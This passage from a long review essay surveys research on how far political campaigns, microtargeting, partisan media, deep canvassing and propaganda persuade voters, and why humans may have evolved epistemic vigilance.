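Weak effects therefore seem normal for short messages about familiar things, not just political ones. But most of these brands had advertised for years, so the estimates mainly show what a little more advertising adds. Lewis and Rao's results also imply that a company can waste money on adverts for years without finding out, and that a sceptic can mistake a profitable campaign for a failure.

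### Finding the better advert

A campaign could do better than average if it knew which of its adverts worked best. Between 2018 and 2020, 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired the company Swayable to test their video adverts. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 experiments on adverts about candidates, which covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The analysis used the complete archive, so campaigns could not leave out adverts that had tested badly.

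Respondents watched either a campaign advert or a public-service film on a subject such as texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

| Elections | Average effect of one advert on vote choice | Standard deviation of the adverts' true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

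The last column excludes variation due to chance. On average, the spread is about half the size of the effect, which means many adverts are 50% more persuasive than average.

It is hard to know in advance which adverts those will be. Research assistants recorded each advert's tone, speaker, use of facts, emotional appeal and other features, but hardly any of these predicted success in more than one kind of election. The only consistent result was that "pushier" adverts raised candidates' favourability more in both sets of 2020 races. That did not hold for votes, and the assistants often disagreed about which adverts were pushy. Stafford writes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that a later study by Broockman and colleagues found that people who work in politics predicted the most persuasive messages no better than the general public did, and that the professionals did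 not agree with each other.

Testing adverts can therefore be very valuable. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is half the average effect, the best advert will be more than 75% more persuasive than the average one.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that could make an advert for $15,000, test it for $2.50 per respondent, and win votes through television advertising at $200 each. With a budget of $5 million and no testing, it would gain 25,000 votes. Spending a little over a tenth of the budget on testing would gain it about 15,000 more. A campaign with $1 million would gain 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. Testing helps the richer campaign more because it can afford more tests and show the winning advert to more people.

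These gains depend on the adverts that do best in surveys also doing best in real campaigns, which nobody has properly tested. Effects in real campaigns are much smaller. For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues put the ratio at about 100 to 1 (1.5 points in a survey against 0.015 in the field), as the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirm. If an advert does well in a survey only because people are paid to watch it to the end, a campaign could gain nothing by choosing it.

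Opponents can run tests too, which would cancel out some of the advantage. Swayable, a company that sells such tests, reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that in 2025 it ran them for the great majority of congressional campaigns in closely contested districts.

### Matching the advert to the person

Microtargeting means using data about people to choose different messages for different individuals. It has caused much alarm, but Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, found surprisingly little research on whether it persuades anyone.

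Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, compared microtargeting directly with simpler strategies. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video adverts about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and trained a statistical model to predict which advert would work best on whom. They then assigned over 5,000 new people to see no advert, a random advert, the advert that had done best overall, or the one the model chose for them.

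Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not make it more effective. The benefit of targeting differed greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

The 70% improvement is small in absolute terms because the original effect is small. If the best single advert changes one mind in 200, targeting raises that to fewer than two in 200. Since targeting on one characteristic was enough, a campaign may gain little from knowing thousands of things about each voter. American campaigns could look up voters' party registration in many states long before Facebook existed.

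Tappin and colleagues' model also depended on thousands of people giving their views after seeing an advert. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see whether a person bought its product and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

During the 2020 election, Harukawa (2021) targeted adverts using a model trained directly on people's choice of candidate. The adverts moved voters without a party who had not yet voted, but did not move partisans. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* tested a newer approach, in which an AI writes a different message for each person, and found no clear advantage over a generic message.

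### Cambridge Analytica

Microtargeting owes much of its reputation to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2014, the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users who took it and on their friends, and passed much of it to the company. Facebook later estimated that this may have affected up to 87 million people. The company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it could work out the personality of every American adult and tailor messages to it. After the story broke in 2018, many people concluded that the company had used stolen data to manipulate Americans into electing Trump and Britons into voting to leave the European Union.

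Cambridge Analytica did misuse data, but there is little evidence that it manipulated voters. The New York Times reported in 2017 that its executives had admitted never using personality profiles in Trump's campaign. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020, after an investigation, that the company had mostly used standard methods and widely available technology, and that some of its own staff doubted its claims. The Commissioner also found that it had played no significant part in the Brexit referendum. Simon notes that even at the time, critics had dismissed its microtargeting as marketing hype. Nobody compared voters who saw its adverts with a random group who did not, so their effect is unknown.

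*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes the first experiment on matching adverts to personality, in which Sandra Matz and colleagues found that people clicked more often on the matched adverts. But the adverts were for consumer products such as cosmetics. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software had decided who saw which advert, so the groups may have differed from the start.

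*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested political adverts in four studies, and people found adverts that matched their personality slightly more persuasive. In a simulation, better matching persuaded 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, enough to swing a close election. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the advert above 3 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and someone can find an advert persuasive without changing their vote. Stafford replotted the data and found that which advert people saw made much more difference than how well it matched their personality.

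People do not seem able to protect themselves from this small effect just by knowing about it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to adverts, but the matched adverts remained more persuasive.

### Russia's campaign in 2016

Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Their posts about race, guns, immigration and the election mostly favoured Trump. Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts over about two years. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that Russian trolls and hackers had probably helped to elect Trump.

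The agency tried to target its adverts by ethnicity, using people's interests as a stand-in, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*. In a later survey, people from the ethnic group an advert was aimed at were less likely than others to notice false information in it or to report it. Targeting may therefore have helped the adverts escape notice, although the survey did not test whether they changed anyone's mind.

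Aggarwal and colleagues put Russia's spending on Facebook adverts at $150,000 and think it implausible that this changed turnout enough to decide the election. Allcott and colleagues' figures suggest that it also gained too few votes. Even at the top of their confidence interval, $1,000 of advertising gained 30 net votes, so $150,000 would have gained about 4,500. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the states that decided the election, by a total of about 78,000.

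Most of the agency's posts were free, so its advertising spending understates its reach. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary posts by surveying nearly 1,500 American Twitter users and identifying the accounts they followed. Just 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts. Those who saw the most tended to be strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. Users also saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from the agency. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or votes. They did not assign exposure at random, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

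Research on adverts and tweets does not settle whether Russia affected the result of the 2016 US presidential election, because it did not measure the effect of the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. American newspapers and television covered the emails for weeks, which gave them a much larger audience than Russia's fake accounts had.

### Trying to raise trust in Houston

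Like the campaigns above that tried to win votes or sow division, honest public information is hard to persuade people with outside surveys. After the 2020 election, many states ran campaigns to restore confidence in how they conduct elections. Similar messages had worked well in survey experiments.

Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment that political scientist Thad Kousser and colleagues ran during the 2024 election to test whether such campaigns work on sceptics in ordinary life. A machine-learning model identified about 148,000 voters in the Houston area as conservatives likely to distrust elections. From late September until just before the vote, a random half of them received postcards, text messages, online videos, display adverts and cable television spots about how officials enforce the laws that protect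 Texas elections.

The campaign did not raise turnout. Among about 6,400 voters who answered a survey, it did not increase general confidence in elections or lower estimates of how often non-citizens vote illegally. Trust in postal voting may have risen slightly.

The messages probably didn't work and then wear off, because the survey took place a month into the campaign, while it was still running. The audience may partly explain the result, since Kousser and colleagues deliberately chose people who were hard to convince. It is also possible that few of them paid attention. A survey of 6,400 people can reliably detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points in the answers to a yes-or-no question. If only one voter in five read the messages, even a 10-point rise in trust among readers would raise the average by only 2 points, which the survey could easily miss.

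## Whether small effects mean that people resist

Kousser and colleagues could not tell whether conservatives in Houston read the postcards and disbelieved them or threw them away unread. Most small effects in field experiments are ambiguous in the same way. A message can have little effect because voters reject it, never take it in, hear an equally good reply an hour later, or already knew what it told them. Only the first of these is resistance to persuasion, so the sceptics need evidence that rejection explains the small effects.

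| Why the effect is small | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| People reject the message | Effects stay small even among people who listened, especially when the message favours the other party |
| They never attend to it | People who do take it in change much more than the average |
| Rival messages cancel it | Each campaign has a clear effect when researchers withhold it from a random group, and an unopposed campaign wins many people over |
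| They already know what it says | Unfamiliar candidates and new facts move people, including loyal partisans, while familiar ones do not |

### Receiving and accepting

Zaller's two steps separate rejection from inattention. Someone receives a message if she notices and understands it, and accepts it if she then lets it change her opinion. Her chance of changing is one probability multiplied by the other:

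P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept | receive)

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more political messages but are less likely to accept those that clash with their values, because they know enough to notice the clash.

| Voters | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly follow politics | 10% | 60% | 6% |
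| Follow it a little | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Follow it closely | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

The least and most attentive voters change at nearly the same low rate, the least attentive because the campaign reaches few of them and the most attentive because it persuades few of those it reaches. If the campaign bought enough airtime to reach everyone, 60% of the least attentive would change, but still only 5% of the most attentive.

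Working America's canvassers persuaded almost nobody in the 2016 general election. Inattention cannot explain this, because Kalla and Broockman compared only people who had begun a conversation at the door. Distrust of the canvassers is not a good explanation either. In North Carolina, the same visits seemed to have a larger effect on votes in the court race, which had no party labels, than in the race for governor, and voters who distrusted the canvassers should have ignored them on both races.

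### Two campaigns that cancel out

Suppose 100,000 voters are evenly split between two parties, and each party's campaign wins over 2,000 of the other's supporters. Each party gains 2 percentage points from its own campaign and loses 2 to its rival's.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side campaigns | 50% | 50% |
| Only A campaigns | 52% | 48% |
| Only B campaigns | 48% | 52% |
| Both campaign | 50% | 50% |

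The election shows no net change, although 4,000 people changed their minds. If only one party stopped trying to persuade voters, it would lose by 4 points.

Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out could explain why party totals barely move during a campaign, but not why most field experiments find such small effects. Suppose researchers withhold party A's leaflets from a random group, and A gets 48% of the vote in that group and 50% elsewhere. The experiment measures the full 2-point effect of A's leaflets, because both groups still receive party B's. The Facebook and Instagram study by Allcott and colleagues is an exception, since it removed both sides' adverts at once.

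Competition can also weaken a message because a voter who hears an accusation and its rebuttal on the same evening may be moved by neither. An experiment that withheld the accusation would then find no effect.

### One more advert in a saturated race

Imagine a voter who rates a candidate from 0 to 100 by averaging everything she has heard about him. If she has heard n things, averaging m, and then hears something that deserves a score of x, her rating changes by

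(x − m)/(n + 1)

Suppose her average rating of the candidate is 50 and a new advert deserves a 70. If she has heard nine things about the candidate before, her average rises by 2 points. If she has heard 199, it rises by 0.1. She is equally open-minded in both cases and gives the advert the same weight as each other thing she has heard, but the effect is 20 times smaller in the second case because the advert is a smaller part of what she knows.

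Real adverts probably have a smaller effect than this, because many repeat a claim that the voter has already taken into account. But the 200th message can have a tiny effect even if the first 199 formed her whole opinion.

### What voters did not know about Joe Biden

In 2020, voters knew far more about Trump, who had been in the news daily for four years, than about Biden, who was still relatively unfamiliar to many people despite eight years as vice president. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, used this difference to test two explanations for why general-election campaigns have small persuasive effects. The first, which they call partisan intoxication, is that voters refuse to believe anything against their own side, and do so more firmly as the election approaches. The second is that voters treat a message as information, and already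 have plenty of it by election day.

Both explanations fit the earlier field experiments, in which campaign contact worked better early on and in races without party labels. But they predict different results for messages about Biden and Trump. If party loyalty made voters ignore messages, messages about either man should fail. If messages work by giving voters information they lack, those about Biden should work better than those about Trump, whether they praise or attack him, because voters knew less about Biden.

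In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann, 2022), Kalla describes four survey experiments that tested 291 messages with 113,742 participants. Messages about Biden moved the margin between the two candidates by about 4 points, or about 2 points of vote share, while messages about Trump moved the margin by about 1.5 points. Specific messages persuaded more people than vague ones. The most effective message in Biden's favour told people how he had helped contain Ebola as vice president and what he had proposed to do about the coronavirus. Another described his childhood in Scranton, where his father struggled to find work.

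Messages in Biden's favour also persuaded some Republicans to vote for him, and strong Republicans shifted towards him about as much as weak ones. People who read criticism of Trump on a particular subject evidently took it in, because they rated him lower on that subject, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed.

One election is weak evidence for a general rule, and Trump may be a special case. People's feelings about him could be both better informed and more closely tied to their identity than their feelings about Biden. If so, loyalty would also predict that messages about him have less effect. The success of specific messages and the movement among strong Republicans are harder to explain by partisan intoxication.

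A survey of more than 100,000 Americans in August 2024 gave a similar result. Broockman and Kalla report in *What's better than calling Trump weird?* that adverts praising Kamala Harris won her votes, whereas adverts attacking Trump made a few of his supporters indifferent but did not win them over to her. A separate survey had found that half of swing-state voters did not know that she opposed cutting Social Security. But the researchers were advising Democratic consultants, and none of the 76 adverts attacked Harris or praised Trump. The test therefore cannot show whether the pro-Harris adverts worked better because they told voters about the less familiar candidate or because they praised a candidate rather than attacking one.

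*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes a survey experiment on whether party leaders can make their followers reject arguments. The experiment used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position, but this did not make the arguments less persuasive.

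Fowler (2020), in *Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?*, reviewed the evidence that elections do little more than count blindly loyal partisans, and found none of it compelling. He points out that many tests cannot distinguish a voter who backs her party out of loyalty from one who agrees with its policies. But Lenz's panels are some evidence against Fowler's view, because many voters in them adopted their candidate's policy instead of choosing a candidate whose policy they liked.

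Nickerson and Rogers (2020) take the opposite side in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, arguing that studies which isolate one message from the noise of a real campaign overstate its effect, partly because voters' party identities are not fully active at the time. Broockman and Kalla ran their experiments during a presidential election, but in a questionnaire, and Kalla told Grossmann that nobody should expect effects of that size in the field. He put more trust in the comparison between messages.

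Kalla also thinks that campaigns may have been sending poor messages. The first large experiment on using mail to raise turnout, in New Haven in 1998, found essentially no effect. Mail became effective only after researchers began using social pressure in it, so the New Haven result did not mean that voters ignore their mail.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

A stricter test of resistance is to have people spend hours with a source they dislike. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, did this with regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News. They used records from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and almost no CNN, whose coverage is more liberal. They recruited 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for money, and paid a random 304 of them $15 an hour to watch it for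 about four weeks in September 2020.

Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the researchers quizzed participants about the programmes to check that they had watched, and paid only those who passed. On average, participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or more than 20 hours in total, whereas a typical political advert lasts half a minute.

Three days after the payments stopped, the CNN group differed from the others on many subjects that CNN had covered:

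| Belief or attitude | Effect of watching CNN |
|---|---|
| Other countries had controlled the pandemic better | 6 points more likely to agree |
| Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely to agree |
| Support for voting by post | 7 points higher |
| More police would be shot if Biden won | 13 points less likely to agree |
| Warmth towards Trump | 3 points lower |
| Vote for president | no detectable effect |
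| Party identification | no detectable effect |

The first three figures come from Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* and the fourth from CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Opinions on race, climate change and policing did not change. With 763 people, nearly all Republicans, the experiment could have missed a shift of two or three points in the vote.

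These viewers learned from CNN while still distrusting it, which is a problem for the sceptics' claim that people are safe from sources they do not trust. Their opinion of CNN did not improve, but their opinion of Fox got worse, and they became more likely to doubt that Fox would report anything bad about Trump. Much of what they learned was news that Fox had left out, though CNN is selective too. CJR quotes Kalla as saying that Fox covered the Abraham Accords, Trump's diplomatic agreements between Israel and Arab states, about 15 times as much as CNN did.

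The experiment's results may not apply to other Fox viewers, because everyone who took part had agreed to watch CNN if paid and may have been more open-minded. Participants also knew who was paying them, which could have influenced some of their answers.

After two months, most participants had gone back to Fox and almost completely to their earlier opinions, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). Kalla, however, called the later data inconclusive in Yale Alumni Magazine. If the effect did fade, the viewers may not have rejected what they had learned, since they were again hearing the other side from Fox for many hours a week. The main obstacle was getting people to watch CNN. They accepted much of what it told them, but they had to be paid more than $300 each to watch, and they stopped when the payments ended.

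### A channel that people keep watching

Fox News launched in October 1996, and people watched it without being paid to. By November 2000, cable companies carried it in about a fifth of American towns with cable. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years for reasons unconnected with their politics, such as which cable company served them. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had Fox. Before the channel existed, those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than the others.

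The gain across the whole country was only about 0.15 to 0.2 points, or 200,000 votes, because most households could not yet get Fox. The persuasion rate was much higher, at 3% to 8% if viewers include everyone who remembered watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% if they include only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed people's general outlook. Some of the gain came from higher turnout.

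The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if rival sources weaken each other. It did not shrink between 2000 and 2004. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this counts against the idea that viewers correct for bias, because by 2004 viewers had had years to notice the channel's slant, and those who properly allowed for it should have stopped being persuaded.

Later studies relied on the fact that cable companies happened to give Fox different channel numbers in different places. Viewers flipping through channels watch more of those with low numbers. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, estimate that Fox raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because it had a lower channel number. The 2.5 minutes is an average, probably of a few people who became regular viewers and many who watched no more than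 before, which makes so large an effect more plausible.

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, followed this effect over two decades. Moving Fox one standard deviation towards the front of the channel line-up had little effect on the Republican presidential vote in 2000 or 2004, but raised it by about 0.5 percentage points in 2012 and about 0.6 in 2016 and 2020. Surveys of about 661,000 people suggest that it also raised the share who called themselves Republicans by about 0.75 points from 2006 onwards. That estimate is less certain, but Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *From viewers to voters*. Years of persuasion may therefore change even party identification, which short campaigns hardly change.

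The contrast with the CNN experiment suggests that media influence lasts as long as people keep watching. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that features unrelated to politics attract people to partisan channels, where they form a habit of watching a slant they only partly share. The researcher David Rothschild said at a conference that television audiences keep watching one-sided news month after month, while people online move in and out of it (reported by Aguiar, 2022, in *United Facts of America*). Chatbots also have trouble holding people's attention. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of arguments inserted into other chats had about as little effect as campaign adverts.

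### Ten minutes about prejudice

Deep canvassing is an exception to the rule that influence needs long exposure. The canvasser asks about the voter's experiences, listens without judging, and tells a story in return, rather than reciting a case. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested this method in South Florida with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. Some voters talked with a canvasser for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, while the rest talked about recycling. In the conversations about prejudice, the canvasser encouraged voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different.

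The conversations reduced prejudice by more than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, even after the researchers showed voters arguments against it.

A larger test on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants found a much smaller effect. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. In the first, conversations that included an exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations with only arguments had no effect.

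Some of the best evidence of resistance in this literature is that arguments alone failed to persuade voters. These voters were listening, no one was arguing the other side, and the same canvassers succeeded when they also exchanged stories with voters. Voters may have heard the arguments many times before, whereas a stranger's story is always new. But it seems at least as likely that people are less defensive once someone has listened to them.

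Deep canvassing may also change votes. People's Action, a progressive campaign group that used it in 2020, reported in its own memo that the conversations increased Biden's margin. Since the group had an interest in the result, this is weaker evidence than the experiments on prejudice.

### Propaganda without an opposition

If rival messages limit persuasion, a government that silences its rivals should persuade more people. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, provides a test by comparing places in 1930s Germany with better and worse radio reception. Until 1933, the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts, and radio helped them in the election that March. It later helped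 them recruit party members and led some ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

For 12 years the Nazis controlled schools that German children had to attend. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Voigtländer and Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare people born at different times. Among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis, the share with extreme anti-Semitic views was two to three times the share in the whole population. The Nazis had been out of power for half a century, so neither fear of the regime nor hope of reward can explain those answers.

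Both studies support the usual reply that this propaganda worked mainly on people already disposed to agree. Anti-Semitic broadcasts had the most effect in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and seem to have backfired where there was little. Schooling had the most effect in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses such results to argue that even totalitarian propaganda converts few people.

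But people can be disposed to agree with propaganda without already agreeing with it. Children at school in 1935 had not voted in 1912, and a man with an ordinary local prejudice had not yet reported his neighbour to the police. The propaganda turned existing inclinations into extreme beliefs and actions, which is a large effect even if it could not have done so without them. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, however, because the Nazis also used violence, and children learned from parents and friends who had heard the same propaganda.

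### How much is left for resistance to explain

For general-election campaigns, familiarity is the best of the four explanations. It explains why effects are stronger early in a race, for lesser-known candidates and for offices that few people follow. It also accounts for the strong Republicans who moved towards Biden. Inattention probably matters more for postcards, online adverts and news from the other side. Cancellation helps to explain why election totals are stable, and the Nazi case suggests that whether opponents are allowed to answer matters a good deal.

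Familiarity cannot be the full explanation. Voters who handled information perfectly would discount a campaign's claims, because the campaign has an incentive to mislead them, and would have learned to allow for Fox's slant. Real voters seem to discount too little, which makes them easier to persuade than the theory implies.

People do sometimes resist, depending on the message and the person. White voters in North Carolina moved away from the candidate the canvassers supported, and Germans in places with little anti-Semitism moved away from the propaganda. A party label may also lead voters to reject a message, but this is hard to separate from the effect of familiarity, because voters learn so much about a candidate from the label itself.

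A failure to change people's minds would show that people in general are hard to persuade only if they had listened to a good argument they had not heard before and nobody had argued back. The last weeks of a presidential campaign meet almost none of these conditions.

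## Whether humans evolved to resist manipulation

One of the sceptics' reasons that Barnes listed is that natural selection left few easy ways to manipulate people. This argument began with biologists who studied animals, and it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it.

### From animal signals to human speech

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, compared animal calls and displays to advertising and propaganda, whereas biologists had mainly thought of them as ways of sharing information. They argued that manipulation commonly evolves from "mind-reading", or predicting another animal's behaviour from small signs. A dog that sees a rival bare its teeth can expect a bite and run away. But once dogs react to bared teeth, a weak dog can scare off a rival by baring its teeth with no intention of fighting. Selection then favours dogs that are harder to bluff, which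 in turn favours better bluffers.

Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, tested this reasoning with game theory and computer simulations. In his simplest model, one animal knows something that another does not, such as whether there is food nearby. The first animal can send a signal with a little effort, and the second can either ignore it or expend effort to respond. Signalling evolved only when both animals gained from it. The arms race of effortful signals that Krebs and Dawkins expected between rivals never started, because an animal can ignore signals that harm it.

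People are harder to model because their interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Testimony and Argumentation*, Sperber (2001) argues that a speaker gains when the listener believes her, whether or not she is telling the truth. The listener gains by believing a truth and loses by believing a lie. If he believes nothing, he neither gains nor loses. Speakers would soon take advantage of a listener who believed everything, so he does best to adjust his trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. Sperber thinks no method of doing this is foolproof.

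*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans evolved mental mechanisms for adjusting how much they trust what others tell them, which it calls "epistemic vigilance". People depend on what others tell them far more than other animals do, even though others often have reasons to mislead them. If listening had harmed people on average, selection would have favoured those who ignored speech. Since people still listen, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit from listening. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing that they do so.

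Some signals are impossible to fake, so the receiver doesn't have to do all the filtering. When wild dogs approach, some gazelles jump up and down on the spot, which a sick or injured gazelle cannot do. The dogs can therefore trust the display and chase a slower animal. Speech offers no such guarantee, because lying takes no more physical effort than telling the truth. Fear for their reputation can keep speakers honest, but only if listeners remember who misled them, which is itself a form of vigilance.

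### Did people begin gullible or closed?

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, later made the case for a general audience in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that people more likely began by ignoring most messages and became more open as they got better at checking them. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to show them where something is, since they have little reason to trust each other, and our distant ancestors may have been similar. Mercier therefore prefers the term "open vigilance" and rejects the idea that liars and listeners have been in an arms race, because it suggests that people began gullible and slowly became sceptical.

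If people are gullible by default, a persuader could get past their defences by exhausting or distracting them. If they are closed to persuasion by default, exhaustion should make them harder to persuade. Mercier says the research supports the second prediction, and that tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds. During the Korean War, Chinese and Korean captors starved and beat prisoners of war and made them study communism for hours on end, but converted hardly any of them.

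Chimpanzees are not our ancestors, as Mercier acknowledges, so his history is partly guesswork. Even if our ancestors started out closed to influence, an arms race could have begun later, like the one Sperber describes in his 2001 paper. Listeners began to check whether a message was consistent with itself and with what they already knew. Speakers responded by displaying their consistency with words such as "if" and "therefore". Listeners then learned to examine arguments, and speakers learned to make better ones, including bad arguments that look good. On this account, as people became open to argument, they also became vulnerable to clever arguments.

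### When listening is worth the risk

A simple model shows how wary a listener ought to be. Suppose she gains b by acting on good advice and loses c by acting on bad advice, and the advice is good with probability p. Her average gain from acting on it is

pb − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only when

p > c/(b + c)

For example, a stranger might offer someone an investment that would earn her $1,000 if it is genuine and lose her $9,000 if it is not. With a gain of b = 1 and a loss of c = 9, in thousands of dollars, she should accept only if the chance that it is genuine exceeds 0.9, and few offers from strangers are that likely to be genuine.

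The same figures show what selection would favour over many messages. Suppose a listener can develop a filter that rejects 80% of bad advice but also 10% of good advice. The table gives her total gain or loss from 100 messages.

| Bad messages per 100 | Believes everything | Uses the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 87.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 76.5 |
| 20 | −100 | 36 |
| 40 | −300 | −18 |

When 20 messages in 100 are bad, a listener gains from listening only if she filters what she hears, which is the central point of the evolutionary argument. Even then, she accepts four of the 20 bad messages. When only one message in 100 is bad, she does better to believe everyone than to use the filter. People could therefore have kept listening for hundreds of thousands of years with a filter that let through many lies, as long as they gained more from the truths than they lost from the lies.

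The model's result is very different for political opinions, because a mistaken opinion usually does its holder almost no harm. Suppose that believing a rumour about a politician gives someone a good story to tell her friends (b = 1), and that being wrong would only embarrass her a little (c = 0.1). She then gains by believing it if its chance of being true is above 0.09. Voting is similar. If the wrong government would cost her $10,000, but her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, the expected cost of voting wrongly is one cent.

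Mercier accepts that people are less careful about beliefs that do not affect them. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold with complete confidence but seldom act on. In 2016, many Americans said they believed leading Democrats were running a paedophile ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. According to Harkness's (2020) review of Mercier's book, only one man turned up with a gun, while most believers did no more than leave the restaurant a one-star review. People who truly thought children were in danger would presumably have done more.

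This is a good reason to doubt that everyone who repeats an absurd rumour has been fooled, but it is not very reassuring about politics. A single gunman endangered everyone in the restaurant, and Mercier acknowledges that a belief can do serious harm to a country even if it does little harm to each person who holds it.

Voters plainly won't believe just anything, although the model might seem to predict that they will. One likely reason is that some opinions can harm their relationships. A woman whose friends are all Republicans may lose nothing by being wrong about tariffs but a good deal by disagreeing with her friends. In that case, c is what she loses by being disloyal, and her vigilance protects her standing with her friends instead of the truth of her beliefs. She would be hard for the other party to persuade and easy for her own, much like the voters in Lenz's panels who adopted their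 candidate's policies.

### Four ways to check a message

Psychologists have tested four checks that people can make when they hear a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether the speaker is competent, whether the speaker means well, and whether the argument is sound.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. They then showed participants an answer supposedly given by someone else and let them revise their own. On average, people moved only 23% of the way towards the other answer, so someone who had said 60 and then saw 70 would typically end up at about 62. In three further experiments, the figure was between 16% and 20%, even when the researchers asked for answers as quickly as possible. Caution therefore seems to be people's immediate reaction.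 The other answers were in fact correct, so participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted them.

For one question in the same experiments, the researchers told participants that an arbitrary number was their own earlier answer, and presented their real answer as the stranger's. About three-quarters did not notice. Those participants moved only 39% of the way towards the "stranger's" answer, so they were defending a number they had never chosen. The check seems to have a weakness, because it protects whatever people take to be their own opinion, even if someone else planted it.

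It is less clear that this works for politics. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) gave Argentinians false reports of their own answers to political questions. This did not change their voting intentions, although researchers in Sweden had found that a similar trick could change how people there intended to vote. The Argentinians were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change.

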